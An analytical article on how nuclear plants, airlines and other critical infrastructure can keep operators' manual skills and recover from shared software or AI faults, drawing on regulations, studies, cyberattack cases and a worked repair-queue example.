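If a test shows that some crews have become too slow without their AI adviser, the plant has to give them more practice. Nuclear plants and airlines already have rules and habits for this, most of them older than today's AI tools. These rules and habits mainly prepare people for equipment failures at one site, but a shared software fault may leave dozens of sites working by hand at once, all waiting for the same few experts.

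### What reactor operators have to practise

American reactor operators go through requalification, a cycle of training and tests that lasts up to two years and then repeats. The federal regulations in force in August 2026, published online in the eCFR, list 27 operations and malfunctions that operators must practise if they apply to the plant's design. Operators practise 12 of these every year, including starting the reactor, controlling the feedwater by hand, and coping with a loss of coolant or electrical power. They practise the other 15 every two years. They can do most of this work on a simulator that closely resembles their plant.

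Several of the two-yearly items resemble a software failure: the loss of a protection system channel, a fault in an automatic control that affects the nuclear reaction, and a failure of the nuclear instruments. But each describes a single failure, and none involves every display showing the same false value. The NRC may approve a different programme if the plant bases it on a systematic analysis of what operators need to learn. A plant that relies on shared software could therefore add a scenario with false readings on every display, but the list does not require it.

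Two years is a long gap between rehearsals, given how much the trainees in the 1971 flying experiment forgot in four months. Reactor operators probably forget more slowly, though, because they keep working between rehearsals.

The rules also require an operator to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to duty. This keeps operators familiar with the plant's current condition but does little to maintain skills that the automation has taken over, because an operator could meet the requirement by watching screens for all five shifts.

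Most of the cost is staff time. Suppose a plant has six crews and each spends every sixth week in training. The plant then employs six crews to do the work of five, which is 20 per cent more people than it needs to fill the shifts. Each crew gets about 43 training days a year. One day a quarter on shared software failures would take up nearly a tenth of them, so the plant would have to drop other training or hire more people. The regulator needs staff too. The NRC inspects each programme every two years with at least two examiners, who normally spend a week on site.

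Simulators let crews practice emergencies without putting the reactor at risk. When a crew rehearses an emergency at the real control panel, the rules allow operators to discuss each action without touching the controls. This is safe, but the crew won't learn that a step takes four minutes instead of two.

These requirements may change. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists a proposed rule on reactor licensing, decommissioning and "Operational Oversight", which the NRC planned to publish on 14 September and make final by the end of March 2027. The timeline gives only the rule's title, so it does not show whether the rule covers requalification.

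### Flying by hand on ordinary flights

Airline pilots can also practise on the job by switching off part of the automation during a normal flight. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, recommends practices for airlines and training centres in *Flightpath Management* (2022). In an excerpt that the user bLizZuE posted on the pilots' forum Jetcareers, the regulator encourages pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and perhaps entire flights. In a separate safety alert, the FAA asks airlines to build its advice on manual flying into their policies, training and proficiency checks.

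There is some evidence that this kind of practice helps. A regional paper from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, quotes a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann in which copilots of the long-haul Airbus A340 generally had more difficulty than copilots of the short-haul A320. Long-haul crews make far fewer landings, so lack of practice is a likely reason, although the two groups also flew different aircraft. An FAA working group on cockpit automation concluded that lack of practice had contributed to the decline of manual flying skills.

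However, the advice may miss pilots' weakest skill. The posted excerpt gives five examples of what to switch on and off, all combinations of the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight director. None involves turning off the navigation computer, which the 747 pilots in Casner's study had the most trouble doing without. Pilots can practise navigating with everything switched on by working out the next turn or descent themselves before they look at the display. Control-room operators could similarly work out the next level or pressure reading before they check it.

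Practising on a flight with passengers carries some risk. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes the FAA's advice as a balance in which pilots still use automation to reduce their workload when appropriate. This means practising in good weather and quiet airspace. According to the ICAO paper, many pilots are reluctant or unable to practise at all. Reactor operators have fewer safe opportunities than pilots because a mistake while adjusting the feedwater by hand can shut the reactor down. They therefore need to do more of their practice on a simulator.

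### Switching the AI off

Stein recommends that people who review safety documents do some reviews without AI on a fixed schedule, so that they can still judge the AI's work. The organisation must then keep the older analysis tools, underlying data and manual procedures usable. He cites no trial of such a schedule, but compares it to aviation training that exposes pilots to deliberate automation failures.

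Control-room crews would lose little time by working some shifts without an advisory tool. If the tool saves a crew an hour per shift and the plant switches it off for one shift in 20, the crew loses an average of three minutes per shift. An operator who works 40 shifts a quarter would work two of them unaided. Shifts without the tool would help operators keep up the habit of reading the plant for themselves, but a quiet shift gives them little to diagnose, so they would still need the simulator for rare faults.

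The main risk is that the crew overlooks something the adviser would have noticed. The plant could reduce this risk by leaving the adviser running and showing its output only to a supervisor, who would step in if it flagged a real danger. The plant could also compare the adviser's output with the crew's actions afterwards to learn what its crews miss.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

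Operators can also practise diagnosis while using the adviser, by writing down their own conclusion before seeing the adviser's. Stein recommends this only for findings that matter to safety, because independent review of everything would cost too much. He doesn't cite a test of the remedy itself.

In an emergency, a crew that reaches its own diagnosis before consulting an adviser takes longer to act. In the earlier example, the crew had 30 minutes and needed 23, of which diagnosis took 10. If an adviser could supply a diagnosis in three minutes, a crew that relied on it would act after 16 minutes. A crew that reached its own conclusion first, then took a minute to compare the two, would act after 24. Judging first therefore gives up all seven minutes the adviser could have saved. This is acceptable if the plant's safety analysis doesn't rely on that saving, which is a sensible rule anyway,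 since the crew may have to manage without the adviser.

The habit also produces useful records. Stein suggests tracking how often people accept or change the AI's recommendations. If they make fewer changes over time, they may have stopped checking the recommendations, or the AI may have improved. The planted errors he recommends can help distinguish between the two. He adds that rules about independent judgement won't be enough if managers penalise people who disagree with the machine.

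### What retiring staff take with them

Much of what experienced operators know is tacit knowledge, learned through practice and never written down. An operator may know that one pump always sounds rough for a minute after starting, or that a certain gauge sticks in cold weather. The procedures leave this out, perhaps because everyone on shift knew it when an engineer wrote them.

POWER's *Fewer People, Older Assets, Higher Stakes* quotes an estimate by Ahmed Wafi, a director at the automation supplier Schneider Electric, that roughly 40 per cent of plant operators will retire by the end of the decade. If they left at random, know-how shared by three operators would be lost in about 6 per cent of cases (0.4³). But people who share old know-how often learned it together, for instance while bringing a new plant into service, and are about the same age. Having three such people protects a plant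 well if one of them resigns, but they may all retire within a few years of each other, which puts the chance of losing the knowledge closer to 40 per cent.

A plant's loss of expertise may go unnoticed because it affects only unusual situations. New plants will also compete for the experienced people who remain. Matt Pistner of the power company NRG Energy said the United States needs 20 new gas plants a year through 2030, compared with one or two a year over the past decade or more.

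Pistner and his colleague Robert Patrick want to reduce what workers have to know by building plants to standard designs. Patrick also prefers to use a few suppliers who already know the company's standards. This is a reasonable response to a shortage of experts, but it means more plants share a design and its flaws. The company would need less individual expertise in normal times but might need more after a shared failure.

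### An AI assistant as a store of knowledge

Supporters of AI assistants point out that a lot of experience is already written down in event reports, work orders and shift logs, but staff can't find it in time. Trey Lauderdale of Atomic Canyon makes this argument for the company's nuclear assistant, NIVA. Frank Sturniolo of Constellation, whose staff use NIVA, said Constellation was exploring how AI tools could "support knowledge transfer". Because NIVA searches by meaning, a technician who asks about a chattering relay could find an old report that described the problem in different words.

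The argument is most convincing for rare events. Suppose a fault occurs once in 500 reactor-years. An operator who spends a 30-year career at one reactor has about a 6 per cent chance of ever seeing it, but the 94 American reactors would together experience it five or six times in those 30 years. A newcomer with a good search tool could read about all of them, while most veterans would never have seen one. The tool is also available at night and after the people who wrote the reports have retired.

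An assistant might also capture knowledge that was never written down. Wafi proposes that AI systems first make recommendations for operators to review before anyone acts on them, so that the operators' corrections record what they know. In Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* (2026), Nuclearn's co-founder Jerrold Vincent calls simulators one of the richest sources of plant-specific data for an AI system. Recordings of veteran crews handling simulated faults could preserve actions that the crews would never think to document.

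But written records leave out much of what an expert does. A report may name the part that failed without mentioning the smell that made a technician open the cabinet. Many reports in the industry's database don't give the cause. Wafi's method also needs experienced operators to correct the AI, and he estimates that many of them will soon be gone. He sees the advisory stage as a step towards letting AI control equipment directly, one control loop at a time. Operators would lose another chance to practise with each loop the AI took over.

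Ready answers may also keep newcomers from acquiring the knowledge themselves, as Shen and Tamkin's experiment with programmers suggests. A trainee who asks the assistant why a pump sounds rough gets an immediate explanation but doesn't learn to recognise the sound, whereas a veteran might take the trainee to the pump to listen. The plant can reduce this risk by having trainees attempt a diagnosis before they consult the assistant, and by hiring successors before the veterans leave. Six months of overlap means paying two salaries for one job, which is expensive but preserves knowledge that no document contains.

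An assistant is probably a poor substitute for an apprenticeship, though it should help staff find what they need in the written record. It may also be unavailable when staff need it most. If it runs on a vendor's servers, they lose it as soon as they disconnect from the network, so they still need the essential instructions on paper.

### What the cyber agencies advise

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is advice from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and eight US and foreign partner agencies. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when the AI or the whole system fails. Operators may also misread the AI's output, lack the expertise to deal with its faults, or overlook safety information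 that the AI misses.

Their main recommendations for owners of critical infrastructure are practical:

- Train staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses, and to know what to do if it is wrong.
- Write contracts that give the operator control over disabling AI features.
- Make sure that every process that uses AI can go back to conventional automation or manual control.
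- Decide in advance how badly the AI may perform before the plant stops using it.
- Include ways to bypass or replace a failed AI system in the plans for safety and incident response.

The agencies also write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

The advice is voluntary. It leaves the hardest part to the owners, because it contains no figures for how quickly skills fade or how often staff should practise, and sets no standard for them to reach. A manual fallback is useful only if someone on shift can still operate it, so each process that gains an AI also needs its own practice programme. The agencies suggest that keeping people involved in decisions maintains their training. That is doubtful if people only approve recommendations, because approving a valve setting every day doesn't give them practice in choosing one.

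### Recovering from a shared fault

After an ordinary breakdown, staff restart the machine or switch to the spare. If the fault is shared, this may simply repeat the failure, so they need a different sequence:

1. **Recognise that the fault is shared.** Two redundant channels that stop within minutes of each other are a strong sign. A phone call to another site with the same product may confirm it.
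2. **Stop updates.** An update may be the cause, in which case sites that have not received it are still safe. Even if it isn't, a system is easier to diagnose when nobody is changing it.
3. **Isolate the affected equipment** from networks and shared data. This also cuts off remote experts, so staff need telephone numbers and procedures on paper.
4. **Go to manual control** without waiting for a diagnosis, using instruments that do not depend on the failed software.
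5. **Restore in a safe order.** Electrical power and independent instruments come first, then the protection systems, and only then the equipment they protect. Grid operators reconnect customers in small blocks so that demand does not outrun supply. Where several sites or channels need the same repair, staff should try it on one and watch the result.
6. **Return to automation only after finding the cause.** NATS restarted its flight-plan program several times, and the same plan stopped it each time.

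The last step can be very slow. Finding the Ohio bug took about eight weeks, and few organisations could work by hand for that long. If a plant can't wait, it could run an older software version known to lack the fault, or return to automation with an independent device that would immediately reveal if the fault recurred.

### Ukraine in 2015 and Norsk Hydro in 2019

Two cyberattacks tested how well organisations could work by hand. On 23 December 2015, attackers who had stolen staff passwords took over control-room computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors. They opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also erased computers and corrupted the devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could not close the breakers from the control room.

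Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The control centres' computers were still not fully working more than two months later. Power returned quickly because the companies still had people who knew how to switch by hand and equipment that allowed it. The task was also easier than recovering from a complete collapse, because the national transmission grid was still running and the crews only had to reconnect to it.

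On 19 March 2019, attackers encrypted files on computers at the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro and demanded payment to unlock them. The attack affected about 22,000 computers at 170 sites in 40 countries. The company disconnected its sites from the network, refused to pay, and rebuilt its systems from backups. Meanwhile, staff ran what they could by hand and on paper.

The company's smelters kept producing with extra manual work, but the division that shapes aluminium into products fell to about half its normal output at first. After a week, most of that division was back to 70 or 80 per cent, but the unit that makes building systems was still almost at a standstill. The company estimated the cost for the first half of 2019 at 550 to 650 million kroner.

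According to the BBC, some long-retired workers came back to show colleagues how to run production the old way. Their help was valuable, but it was lucky that they were available and still remembered how to do it. A plant that automated 20 years ago may no longer have any such workers to call on.

Unlike in these attacks, nobody would be trying to obstruct the repair of an accidental fault, but there might also be no ransom note to tell staff what had happened. Still, in both attacks, local people restored much of the service well before specialists had rebuilt the computers.

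### Forty sites and eight specialists

Running the system by hand gives the experts time to repair the software. They need more time when more sites have failed, because the sites share the same experts.

Suppose a repair takes two specialist-days and the vendor has eight specialists. If one site fails, a specialist repairs it in two days, or two working together might do it in one. If a shared fault stops 40 sites, the work comes to 80 specialist-days:

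40 sites × 2 specialist-days ÷ 8 specialists = 10 days

The specialists finish eight sites every two days. The average site is back after six days and the last one after ten, five times as long as if it had failed alone. The vendor may have met its contractual two-day repair deadline every time until then, because it had never had to repair 40 sites at once.

Ten days is also an optimistic figure. It assumes that the specialists already know the cause, travel instantly and have no other customers:

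| Situation | Last site repaired after |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 10 days |
| The vendor needs three days to find the cause | 13 days |
| Each visit includes a day of travel | 15 days |
| Another 40 sites elsewhere have the same fault | 20 days |
| Half the 40 sites can repair themselves | 5 days |
| Local staff do three-quarters of the work at every site | 2½ days |

Since no site can be sure of being near the front of the queue, each should plan for the longest plausible wait. In this example that means at least ten days, and preferably 15. For that time, the site has to be able to do the following with its own people:

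- **Reach a safe condition and stay there.** For a reactor, this means shutting down and keeping the core cool. An electricity distributor has to keep hospitals and water pumps supplied. Full production by hand may not be worth preparing for, just as NATS decided against 200 extra staff.
- **See what is happening** without the failed software, from gauges and instruments that staff have practised reading.
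- **Fill the shifts.** If manual work needs six extra people at a time in two 12-hour shifts, ten days require 120 extra shifts. With nobody working more than seven of the ten days, the site needs 18 additional people who know the job. Neighbouring sites can't lend them, because they are short of people too.
- **Find instructions and software offline**, including paper procedures and a copy of the last version known to work.
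- **Do the routine part of the repair.** Local technicians can take a repair drive to each computer, as after the CrowdStrike update, if someone has given them the instructions and the recovery keys.

The last ability shortens the queue the most. If half the sites can make the repair themselves, the others wait at most five days instead of ten, even though they have spent nothing on training. A company that owns all 40 sites therefore has good reason to pay for the training, but if 40 companies own one site each, each may prefer to rely on the vendor and hope that the others have trained their staff. A regulator could correct this by requiring each site to demonstrate the repair in a drill without phone support from the vendor.
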